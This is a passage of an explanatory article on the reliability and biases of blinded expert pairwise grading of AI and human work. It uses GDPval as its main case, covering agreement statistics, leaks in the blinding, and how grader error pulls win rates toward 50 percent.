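# Blinded expert pairwise grading of AI and human work: reliability and biases

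## What blinded pairwise grading is and how its reliability is measured

Blinded pairwise grading measures the quality of work by comparison. A grader who knows the field receives two finished pieces of work, or deliverables, that answer the same request, and says which is better without knowing who or what made either. Psychologists compared handwriting samples this way in the 1920s, and education researchers have since applied the method to school essays and mathematics. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), one deliverable, called the reference deliverable, usually comes from a human professional, and the other comes from an AI system. The AI system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The best-known example is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI company OpenAI in which experts from 44 occupations compared AI deliverables with those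 of experienced professionals. The usefulness of a win rate depends on whether the graders would give the same verdicts again and whether those verdicts reflect quality.

### One comparison from start to finish

The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* describes a GDPval task in which a mechanical engineer has to design a test bench for a cable winding system, using technical specifications supplied as reference files, and deliver a 3D model and a slide deck. A professional engineer and an AI system each complete the task from the same request. The organisers remove names and other labels from the files. Another engineer then reviews the request, the reference files and the two unlabelled deliverables, rates the AI deliverable "better", "worse" or "as good as" the human one, and writes down the reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues code a preference for the AI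 deliverable as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human one as 0.

Pairwise grading takes far more work than checking against an answer key, but most professional work has no single correct answer. A test bench, for example, has no single correct design. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of practising lawyers, explains why even a real-world outcome makes a poor key. A strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one can win because the law plainly favours its side. The main alternative to pairwise grading is a rubric, a list of criteria that graders score separately and add up. Whoever writes the rubric has to foresee everything that will matter, whereas a pairwise grader can decide what matters while comparing the work.

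### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeated grading gives the same result, and validity is whether the grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. Grading can be reliable without being valid. Suppose three accountants compare two cash-flow forecasts. The first has attractive charts and a confident summary, but its formula omits the loan repayments due in the last quarter, which makes an insolvent company look solvent. The second is plain and correct. All three accountants prefer the first forecast, and they prefer it again a month later, so their grading is perfectly consistent even though they chose the wrong forecast.

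Graders may agree because they share expertise or because they share a blind spot, as the accountants' case shows, and it takes an outside check, such as recalculating the spreadsheet, to tell which. Yang and colleagues raise the same worry about graders who converge on surface cues only loosely connected with quality. Some advocates of comparative grading have come close to denying the problem. Alastair Pollitt, an assessment researcher who championed the method for English examinations, asked of agreement among many judges, "isn't that the best evidence for validity we could ask for?" Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, quote him and reply that such "intrinsic validity" cannot by itself support some of the uses that advocates propose, including high-stakes examinations. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative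 judgement*, answered their critique with a summary of validity and reliability findings from a decade of research.

Disagreement also needs careful interpretation, because it has more than one cause. Random error is a slip or fluctuation in a single reading, as when a tired grader skips a tab of the spreadsheet and would have decided differently the next morning. Independent slips tend to cancel out, so adding graders helps. But adding graders doesn't correct a shared bias, which pushes everyone in the same direction, as the charts pushed the accountants, so a larger panel with the same bias only reaches the wrong verdict with more confidence.

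Graders may also disagree because their tastes legitimately differ. Two graders may both read every page carefully and still choose different winners because one values brevity and the other completeness. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* makes this point about GDPval, whose graders may not give accuracy, aesthetics and usability the same weight. Adding graders will show how a profession divides on such a pair, but there may be no true winner to find. A low rate of agreement between graders does not show how much of their disagreement is taste and how much is random error. Showing the same grader the same pair twice partly separates the two, since most random errors will not recur but a grader's tastes will mostly stay the same.

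### Raw agreement, kappa and weighted kappa

Suppose that two graders independently judge the same 100 pairs, with the following (invented) results.

| | Grader 2: AI better | Grader 2: tie | Grader 2: human better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1: AI better** | 28 | 6 | 6 | 40 |
| **Grader 1: tie** | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| **Grader 1: human better** | 6 | 6 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

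Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the verdicts match: 28 + 8 + 28, or 64%. Some of those matches would occur even if the graders paid no attention to the work. Each grader chooses "AI better" 40% of the time, "tie" 20% and "human better" 40%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with these habits would coincide in 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

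κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.64 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Many researchers describe kappa values using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". The scale's categories are arbitrary, as *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses them, points out.

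Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one verdict dominates. If two graders each prefer the human deliverable in 90% of pairs and never declare a tie, unrelated verdicts would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 82% would then give a kappa of zero. But this result depends on the definition of chance agreement. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, also lists a definition in which each grader tosses a fair coin. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the same verdicts give a kappa of 0.64, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial". A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the frequency of each verdict.

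Plain kappa also treats all mismatches alike, although a tie against a win is a smaller disagreement than a win against a loss. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for smaller disagreements. With linear weights, matching verdicts count as 1, verdicts one step apart as 0.5 and opposite verdicts as 0. In the table, 64 pairs match and 24 are one step apart, so the weighted agreement is 0.64 + 0.12 = 0.76. The expected weighted agreement for unrelated verdicts is 0.52, so weighted kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.50.

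Patwardhan and colleagues measure agreement with the same half-credit method that gave 76%. They calculate it as 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, where H₁ and H₂ are the two graders' coded verdicts, and do not correct for chance. They argue that kappa and similar statistics apply less directly to ordered scores. This is a fair objection to plain kappa but a weak one to weighted kappa, which exists for ordered scores. A reader who saw only "76% agreement" for the invented table would not know that graders with unrelated verdicts would have reached 52%.

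### The intraclass correlation

Graders who use a rubric give points instead of verdicts, and the usual measure of reliability for points is the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the deliverables, rather than from differences in the graders' severity or from noise. An ICC of 0.25 means that three quarters of the variation comes from those other sources. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* describes one version of the ICC that treats the graders as a random sample from a larger pool, and another that treats them as the only graders of interest. Benchmark results are meant to generalise to a profession, so the random-sample version is usually the relevant one.

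A published ICC can describe one grader or the average of several, and the difference can be large. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored AI answers to questions about spinal surgery. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.25 for a single rater and 0.50 for the mean of all three. By a standard formula, if one grader has reliability ρ, the mean of k graders has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which gives 0.50 for k = 3 and ρ = 0.25. In *Better Together*, a study of people rating intelligence reports, the average ICC was 0.498 for two raters and 0.897 for fifteen. A panel of mediocre graders can therefore produce a very repeatable average, but averaging doesn't remove any bias they share.

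### Thurstone's law, and whether comparing beats scoring

Kappa and the ICC describe the graders. An older theory turns the graders' inconsistency into a measurement of the work. Louis Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that one person gives different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions. He inferred that the excellence a person perceives in, say, a specimen of handwriting fluctuates around a typical value. If two specimens are close in quality, the fluctuations will often reverse their order, and if they are far apart this will seldom happen. The proportion of "better" verdicts therefore reveals the distance between them:

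S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale of perceived quality, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of their fluctuations. The correlation between the fluctuations is r, and x₁₂ is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of verdicts favouring the first specimen. In the simplest case, the fluctuations are equal in size and uncorrelated, and the distance between the specimens is 1.41 × x₁₂, in units of σ. If 75% of verdicts favour the first specimen, x₁₂ is 0.67 and the specimens are about 0.95 units apart. Thurstone thought this version was suitable for "rather coarse scaling". His law does not allow for ties.

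The term r provides the best theoretical argument for comparing specimens rather than scoring them separately. A grader in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes r positive and shrinks the quantity under the root. Much of the mood's effect therefore drops out of the comparison, whereas a score for one specimen alone would include all of it. The same is true of a grader's habitual harshness or leniency.

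Thurstone's law deals only with comparisons, but later writers, including Yang and colleagues, often credit him with the general claim that people compare more reliably than they score. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs found that authors who make this claim rarely cite anything beyond Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming. Laming held that people are better at comparing things than at judging them in isolation, though he did not think they were good at either.

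In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested scoring directly against pairwise comparison in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned participants either to give each item a number or to pick the larger of two items, then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could test both groups the same way. On distances between cities, people who compared were wrong 17% of the time and people who gave numbers 46%. On the areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. The advantage was small for counting spelling mistakes (40% against 46%), but comparing was faster in all seven tasks. But a single comparison yields less information than a number, and Shah and colleagues show mathematically that comparing gives the better final estimate only when its error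 is low enough to make up for this.

It is less clear whether the result carries over to professional work. The participants were ordinary people making quick judgements, and Thurstone's own specimens could be taken in at a glance, whereas a GDPval comparison took more than an hour on average. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs cite the assessment researcher Tom Bramley's worry that judges of long documents have to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on their own standard of good work. They would then be scoring each document against that standard instead of comparing the two.

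### From verdicts to a scale: Bradley-Terry and Elo

With more than two competitors, researchers want one scale for all of them. Many use the Bradley-Terry model, which replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic curve that is easier to compute. If competitors i and j have qualities wᵢ and wⱼ, the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵢ − wⱼ))

with the scale set so that the noise parameter equals 1. A computer searches for the qualities that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Only differences between qualities have meaning, and a chain of comparisons must connect all the competitors. The model also predicts contests that never took place. If system A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, the odds multiply: A should beat C six times for every loss, or in 86% of comparisons.

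Leaderboards often publish such results as Elo ratings, after the system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. The formula is the same curve with the scale stretched:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56 and 1 / 1.56 is 0.64, so the higher-rated system should win 64% of comparisons.

None of these scales measures whether the graders were right. Thurstone wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that his proportions are "merely proportions of similar judgments", with no objective standard of correctness. He also assumed that graders do not split into groups with prejudices for or against particular features of the work. If half of a profession always prefers the short report and the other half always prefers the long one, the two reports will receive the same rating, as if no grader could tell them apart.

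## GDPval: how experts graded AI work and how often they agreed

GDPval doesn't need Bradley-Terry or Elo because it compares every AI system's work with the same professional's reference deliverable for each task. Patwardhan and colleagues published one version of their paper in October 2025 and presented another in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The ICLR version describes at greater length how OpenAI recruited and supervised its experts.

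### The graders and what they saw

GDPval has 1,320 tasks, but the published human grading covers a "gold subset" of 220, five from each of the 44 occupations. The graders came from the same occupation as the task. Applicants needed at least four years of full-time experience, and OpenAI screened them using their CVs, an AI-assisted interview and, for graders, a questionnaire about the occupation. About one applicant in ten was accepted, and most of the experts were based in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Their pay did not depend on how the AI systems performed, and none of the paper's authors graded.

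A shared occupation is a fairly loose match. "Lawyers" is one of the 44 occupations, and OpenAI's experts came from different sub-specialties, so a litigator may have graded a contract that a contracts specialist would have read differently. This could explain some of the disagreement between graders.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked the human graders which deliverable better fulfilled the request, so each grader had to decide how much, for example, a missing chart mattered compared with a wrong total. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the experts used detailed rubrics, but Patwardhan and colleagues mention rubrics only for their automated grader, an AI model they tested as a cheaper substitute.

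Accounts also differ on how many deliverables a grader saw at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a choice between two, but in the October version of the paper, graders rank "two or more". If a grader ranks one human deliverable and three AI deliverables together, misreading the human one affects all three comparisons. These comparisons therefore provide less information than three from separate graders.

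Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven AI systems. Each system produced three deliverables per task, and three graders judged each deliverable, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per system. The average comparison took over an hour, so grading one system took at least about 2,000 hours of expert time. An expert's first grading of a task took an average of 109 minutes, according to OpenAI's monitoring software. Professionals estimated that doing the same tasks took them an average of 404 minutes. At median wages, a first review cost $86 and the work itself cost $361.

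OpenAI's staff monitored how long experts took, and reviewers flagged careless submissions. OpenAI also paid occasional bonuses to speed up the work, subject to quality checks. These bonuses could tempt graders to skim long spreadsheets, but graders took well over an hour on average, which suggests that most did more than glance at the files. The appendix states that "items were not randomized". If this means graders worked through tasks in a fixed order, tiredness and practice would have affected some tasks more than others.

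### How the blinding leaked

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names of AI models from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the deliverables. They concede that experts may have been able to infer where a deliverable came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Epoch AI makes a stronger claim about the blinding, writing that graders rank the two deliverables "without knowing which is which".

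Formatting faults could also reveal that a deliverable was made by AI. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which a professional would probably have noticed and removed. A grader who saw the squares in one comparison could have recognised them in the next. The squares are also a real defect, so a grader who marked a report down for them may have been judging its quality, its origin or both.

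Repeated grading may also have revealed which deliverable was human, a risk that Patwardhan and colleagues do not discuss. They measured the 109 minutes the first time each expert graded a task, which implies that some experts graded the same task again. The AI deliverable could change between comparisons, but the human reference deliverable stayed the same. An engineer who saw the same test-bench design twice, each time beside a different alternative, could work out that the recurring design was the human one. It is unclear how often this happened.

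It's also unclear which way the leaks would bias the results. OpenAI told its experts what the project was for. A lawyer who suspects that an AI system wrote a memo may check its citations more carefully, which would lower the system's win rate. Another may be impressed that a machine wrote it and grade it more generously. One way to find out would be to ask graders after each verdict which deliverable they think the AI system produced, then compare win rates for correct and incorrect guesses. Patwardhan and colleagues report no such check.

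Clues that reveal which work is AI-made can distort the agreement figure as well as the win rate. If most accountants distrust work that looks machine-made, two accountants who recognise the same AI forecast will tend to reject it, which raises their agreement even though neither has examined the numbers more closely. The Decoder (2025) raised the related concern that AI systems can gain points through neat formatting when the content is no better. A shared preference for neat formatting would also raise agreement.

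### What 70.8% agreement means

For every deliverable with at least two human graders, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each pair of graders with the formula from Section 1, 1 − |H₁ − H₂|. The average score over pairs of graders and over deliverables was 70.8%.

The 71% agreement figure gives half credit for near misses, where one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so graders gave the same verdict less than 71% of the time if there were any near misses. If each grader declared a tie in 10% of comparisons, at most 20% of grader pairs could be near misses. An agreement of 70.8% would then mean that 61% to 71% of pairs matched exactly and 19% to 29% named opposite winners.

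The lowest possible agreement score for three verdicts is 33%. A deliverable gets this score, for example, when two graders prefer the human work and one prefers the AI work, because only one of the three pairs of graders agrees. If ties never occurred, an average of 70.8% would mean that the three graders were unanimous on about 56% of deliverables and split two to one on the other 44%. Graders choosing at random between the human and AI work would be unanimous 25% of the time.

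### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that two graders' verdicts are unrelated, and that each grader prefers the AI deliverable with probability w, declares a tie with probability t and prefers the human deliverable with probability l. They reach opposite verdicts with probability 2wl, which costs a full point. One of them declares a tie and the other does not with probability 2t(1 − t), which costs half a point. On average they will score

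chance agreement = 1 − 2wl − t(1 − t)

If an AI system wins 40% of its comparisons, ties 10% and loses 50%, chance agreement is 1 − 0.40 − 0.09, or 51%. These shares are illustrative but plausible for the better systems in the paper, where graders rated 47.6% of deliverables from the best one, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than the human work or as good. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, an observed agreement of 71% becomes (0.71 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.41, which is about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

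Even 0.41 is probably too high for GDPval as a whole, because the 70.8% average includes weaker systems, for which chance agreement is higher. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues report rates for five of the seven systems. If we ignore ties, chance agreement for these five averages 59%, which would lower the corrected figure to about 0.29. Pooling the five systems before correcting gives about 0.34, because graders then get credit for agreeing that GPT-4o usually loses. These are all rough estimates, and a firm figure would require the individual verdicts.

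If one grader's reliability is between 0.29 and 0.41, Section 1's formula for panels gives a rough estimate of 0.55 to 0.68 for the average of three graders. That is still a weak basis for deciding whether one particular legal memo beat another. A win rate averaged over 1,980 comparisons is much more stable, though random errors also pull it toward 50%.

Weighted kappa takes the order of verdicts into account, as Section 1 explained, so it avoids Patwardhan and colleagues' objection that such statistics fit ordered verdicts less well. They also apply the objection to Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. It holds for the standard form of Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to several graders and ignores order. Krippendorff's alpha, however, has a version for ordered verdicts and can handle missing ones. The paper's formula assumes more than order, since it places a tie exactly halfway between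 a win and a loss. Weighted kappa with linear weights makes the same assumption, and it gives the same result as the correction above when two graders give each verdict at the same rate.

Lopsided verdicts, discussed in Section 1, are a better reason not to rely on kappa alone. If an AI system's work nearly always deserves to lose, a few grading errors can bring kappa close to zero even though nearly every verdict is right. OpenAI could have addressed this by publishing kappa alongside the raw agreement rate and the shares of wins, ties and losses.

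The correction matters most when comparing one AI system with another. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed more about the less capable systems. They explain that such work is easier to distinguish from human work and less likely to win. The second half of their explanation is largely a matter of chance agreement, as these invented cases show:

| AI better / tie / human better | Chance agreement | Raw agreement at a corrected value of 0.41 |
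|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 / 85 | 78% | 87% |
| 25 / 5 / 70 | 60% | 77% |
| 40 / 10 / 50 | 51% | 71% |
| 64 / 10 / 26 | 58% | 75% |

For the weakest system, unrelated verdicts would agree more often than GDPval's graders did on average. Even if graders were equally consistent in all four cases by the corrected measure, their raw agreement would fall as AI systems approached parity and rise again once AI systems pulled ahead. Raw agreement could therefore fall from one generation of AI systems to the next without any change in the graders. Part of the higher agreement on weak systems may still be real, because a large gap in quality is easier to see than a small one.

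### A second look at GPT-5's losses

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts in the same occupations to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human professional's. The experts could call a deliverable catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer), bad and unfit for use, or acceptable but weaker than the human one. They could also reject the original verdict and say that GPT-5's work was better.

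| Second expert's rating of a GPT-5 loss | Approximate share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3% |
| Bad | 26% |
| Acceptable but weaker | 48% |
| GPT-5's work was better | 23% |

A win rate counts every loss the same, whether the AI deliverable lacked a helpful detail or recommended fraud. In this sample, about half of the ratings described work that lost the comparison but that a client could have used. But the 3% may matter more to a hospital or a bank than everything else in the table, and neither a win rate nor an agreement figure would show it.

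Patwardhan and colleagues say that the 23% "roughly corresponds" to the agreement between graders in the main experiment, and a calculation supports this. With 40% wins, 10% ties and 50% losses, and an agreement of 70.8%, a second grader would prefer the AI deliverable in 19% to 29% of the comparisons that a first grader scored as losses. The exact value depends on how often one grader declares a tie when the other doesn't. The calculation assumes that GPT-5's graders agreed about as often as the average.

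The second look differed from the first, however, because experts could tell from the answer options which deliverable was "the model completion" and that the original grader had preferred the human work. Some may have hesitated to overrule a colleague, and others may have judged the AI deliverable differently knowing what it was. There was also no option for a tie, so an expert who thought the two deliverables equally good had to call GPT-5's either weaker or better.

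The reversals also don't show that GPT-5 deserved a higher win rate, because the experts re-examined only its losses, so any change of verdict could only help it. Had they re-examined its wins too, some would have become losses. If the second group of experts had the same overall habits as the first, the reversals in each direction would balance. Suppose GPT-5 had 50 losses and 40 wins, and the second group reversed 23% of the losses, or about 11 or 12. They would then reverse the same number of wins, and the win rate would stay the same.

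The second look also does not show why the experts disagreed. A reversed verdict could mean that the first grader missed a broken formula, or that the second cared less about layout. Repeat verdicts from the same grader would help separate mistakes from differences in preference, but Patwardhan and colleagues report none.

The graders' written reasons might have helped to separate these cases, but the summaries of those reasons differ. In the October version of the paper, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. For the ICLR version, an AI model sorted the reasons into categories, and the failures to follow instructions listed for GPT-5 add up to about 10% of samples and the formatting errors to about 6%. The Patwardhan and colleagues poster for the same conference still describes GPT-5's losses as concentrated in formatting. A missing chart, for example, could reasonably count as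 either a formatting error or a failure to follow instructions.

### Newer results and published criticism

The ICLR poster also reports updated results, in which the best AI system wins or ties in roughly 74% of comparisons with professionals, but it does not give a new agreement figure. A new one would be useful because the original figure, 70.8%, comes from systems that mostly lost, and graders may find it harder to judge work that is better than the professional standard they are used to.

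In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described GDPval v2, an internal successor built from longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. Readers would need to know who or what graded the work, and how consistently, to judge a difference of that size. Grader agreement on the original tasks is a poor guide because longer projects give graders more to read, overlook and weigh.

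The same month, the research firm SemiAnalysis launched a rival benchmark. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for evaluating current AI systems. They argue that its tasks predate AI agents that can work through long assignments on their own. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, SemiAnalysis also objects to the grading because human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

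The objection has some merit, and correcting for chance strengthens it, because unrelated verdicts would have scored at least 51% on agreement for a typical strong system. But it casts more doubt on individual verdicts than on averages over many of them. Some of the disagreement is also to be expected when two deliverables are close in quality, or when professionals have different but defensible tastes.

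GDPx reports the share of tasks that an AI system passes instead of using pairwise preferences, but someone still has to decide what counts as a pass. If two bankers disagree about whether a valuation is good enough to send to a client, a benchmark with one fixed standard can match only one banker's judgment, and its score will not show that they disagreed.

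## How grader error pulls a win rate toward 50 percent

A win rate averaged over thousands of verdicts can still be wrong, because graders' mistakes don't always cancel out. If an AI system produces the worse deliverable in 80 of 100 comparisons, graders have 80 chances to give it a win by mistake and only 20 to deny it one, so its win rate comes out too high. For a system that usually produces the better deliverable, the win rate comes out too low.

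### The formula

Leave ties aside, and suppose that one deliverable in every pair really is better. Let p be the AI system's true win rate and e the grader error rate, which is the probability that a single verdict names the worse deliverable as the better one. The AI system can win because its work is better and the grader sees this, which happens with probability p(1 − e), or because its work is worse and the grader errs, which happens with probability (1 − p)e. Together these give

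observed win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e)

If graders pick the wrong winner at rate e, the measured win rate's distance from 50% is the true distance multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a system with a true win rate of 50% still scores 50%.

GDPval has no answer key against which to count errors, but agreement between graders gives an indirect estimate. Two graders agree when they are both right or both wrong. If their errors are independent and equally frequent,

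agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If we assume there were no ties, GDPval's 71% agreement implies an error rate of about 0.18. The factor 1 − 2e is then about 0.65, so a system with a true win rate of 20% scores about 31%, and one with a true win rate of 80% scores about 69%. The gap between two systems shrinks by the same factor, so systems with true win rates of 20% and 40% would score about 31% and 44%, a gap of 13 points instead of 20.

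Political scientists have derived the same formula for surveys. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) studied surveys in which people choose between two options, such as hypothetical election candidates, each described by a list of attributes. They repeated eight published studies with new respondents and asked each person the first question again at the end, with the options in swapped positions. On average, people made the same choice 77% of the time. By the formula above, a repeat rate of 75% means that about 15% of answers do not match the person's own preference. These repeat rates compare people with themselves, whereas GDPval's agreement figure compares different people, who may also differ in taste.

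### Correcting a win rate

Anyone who knows the error rate can run the formula backwards:

true win rate = (observed win rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

This is a special case of the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease rates for imperfect tests. The general version allows the rates of missed cases and false positives to differ. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a rapid HIV test that came back positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The test correctly identifies 94.1% of infected people and 96.9% of uninfected people, and correcting for its errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 uninfected people.

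In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the estimator on pairwise verdicts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. They treated the users' votes as the truth and a judge model's verdicts as the error-prone measurement. They estimated the judge's error rates from a tenth of the pairs and used them to correct its win rates on the rest. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots. The 95% confidence intervals contained the win rate based on users' votes at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

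On GDPval, the correction fails for the weakest system. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, and with a more exact error rate of 0.178 its true win rate would be (0.125 − 0.178) / (1 − 0.356), or about −8%. A negative win rate is impossible, and Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the assumed error rates could not have produced the data. Graders who err 18% of the time would give GPT-4o wins in about 18% of comparisons even if its work were worse in every one. Ties don't solve the problem. If about a tenth of GPT-4o's comparisons were ties and each counted as half a win, its score would rise to 18%, but its corrected win rate would then be zero, which is hardly more believable.

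The agreement figures are also evidence against a constant error rate. As the previous section described, GDPval's graders agreed more often about weaker systems. If the error rate were constant, they would have agreed equally often about every system, because e is the only variable in the formula for agreement.

### Close pairs cause more errors

A more realistic assumption is that graders err more often when the two deliverables are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses this assumption to simulate human graders. The probability of a correct verdict follows the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, starting at 50% for equal deliverables and rising toward 100% as the gap between them widens. With the simulation's default setting, the curve implies the following rates for graders who err independently:

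| Quality gap | One grader's error rate | Agreement between two graders | Error rate of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 61% | 18% |
| 2 | 12% | 79% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 91% | less than 1% |

This would explain GPT-4o's result. Most of its deliverables were probably far worse than the professional's, so graders seldom mistook the worse one for the better. More of the pairs involving Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest system in the study, would have been close in quality.

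Clayton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their surveys and did not find it. People were about as inconsistent when choosing between similar options as between very different ones, and only artificially extreme choices changed how consistent they were. Both findings can be right, because the choice between a GPT-4o spreadsheet and a professional's may be that extreme. But the surveys give some reason to doubt that the logistic curve describes ordinary differences between competent deliverables.

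Uneven errors also change the average error rate that 71% agreement implies, because the 18% estimate assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that graders are always right on 42% of pairs and guess at random on the other 58%. They will agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, which is still 71% of all pairs, but their average error rate will be 29%. As long as errors are independent and graders do no worse than chance on any pair, the average must lie between 18% and 29%.

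The pull on the win rate may still be weaker than the simple formula suggests, since errors on close pairs go in both directions. If the quality gaps follow a bell curve and each grader's impression of a gap contains a bell-shaped error, as in Thurstone's theory, then a correlation of 0.61 between two graders' impressions produces 71% agreement for a system at parity. With that correlation, a true win rate of 20% would appear as about 26% instead of 31%, and GPT-4o's 12.5% would correspond to a true rate of about 7%. These figures depend on the assumed curves, but they are at least possible.

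Grader error can also move a win rate away from 50% if graders misjudge wins and losses at different rates. A weak system's wins may be narrow and most of its losses obvious, so graders may misjudge its wins more often. Suppose a system's true win rate is 10%, and graders misjudge 20% of its wins and 5% of its losses. They will credit it with 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%, which is closer to 50% than its true rate. If its true win rate is instead 15%, and graders misjudge 40% of its wins and 4% of its losses, they will credit it with 9% + 3.4% = 12.4%, which is further from 50%.

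Lee and colleagues give the general rule. Errors pull the observed rate toward the point at which false wins and false losses balance:

balance point = error rate on losses / (error rate on losses + error rate on wins)

When the two error rates are equal, the balance point, where the errors cancel out, is 50%. Unequal error rates move it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviewers of scientific papers, a judge model decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of true matches and 96.8% of non-matches, which puts the balance point at about 20%. The raw match rate for pairs of AI reviewers was already about 20%, so correcting for the judge's errors made almost no difference. A raw rate of 5% would fall to about 2%.

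Comparing systems is especially risky when graders' error rates differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models mark two AI systems' answers to exam questions. One judge was much better at telling right from wrong biology answers when they came from the first system than when they came from the second. Correcting both systems' scores with the same error rates led to a confident but false conclusion about which system was more accurate. Raw win rates can also mislead. If system A has a true win rate of 30% and graders err on 5% of its comparisons, its measured win rate is 32%. System B, with a true win rate of 25% and an error rate of 20%, has a measured win rate of 35% and appears to be better.

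### More verdicts and larger panels

Collecting more single verdicts makes a win rate more precise but not more accurate. If a system's true win rate is 20% and graders err 18% of the time, 100 independent verdicts give an estimate of about 31%, plus or minus 9 points, so the interval just misses the true rate. With 1,980 verdicts, the margin shrinks to 2 points but the estimate stays near 31%, which leaves the interval much further from the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 verdicts from an error-prone judge, uncorrected 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true rate.

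A majority vote reduces the pull toward 50 percent. If graders' errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. An error rate of 0.18 falls to about 0.09, and a true win rate of 20% would then appear as 25%. GDPval already has three graders for each deliverable, but Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate by single verdicts. Using majority verdicts would require no extra grading, though they help least on the closest pairs, as the table above shows.

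A simple majority vote counts careless and careful graders equally. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) describes methods that estimate each grader's reliability and take it into account. These methods help when some graders are better than others, but not when all of them make the same mistake.

Shared mistakes also make the estimate of e too low, because graders who make the same mistake agree with each other. Suppose that in 10% of pairs an attractive layout leads every grader to prefer the worse deliverable. For overall agreement to be 71%, each grader would have to err independently on about 20% of the remaining pairs. A single grader would then be wrong 28% of the time, a majority of three 20%, and even an unlimited panel 10%. If the attractive layout always belonged to the AI deliverable, the unlimited panel would give a system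 with a true win rate of 50% a score of 60%, so the bias would push the score away from 50%.

### Why 1,980 comparisons are not 1,980 independent observations

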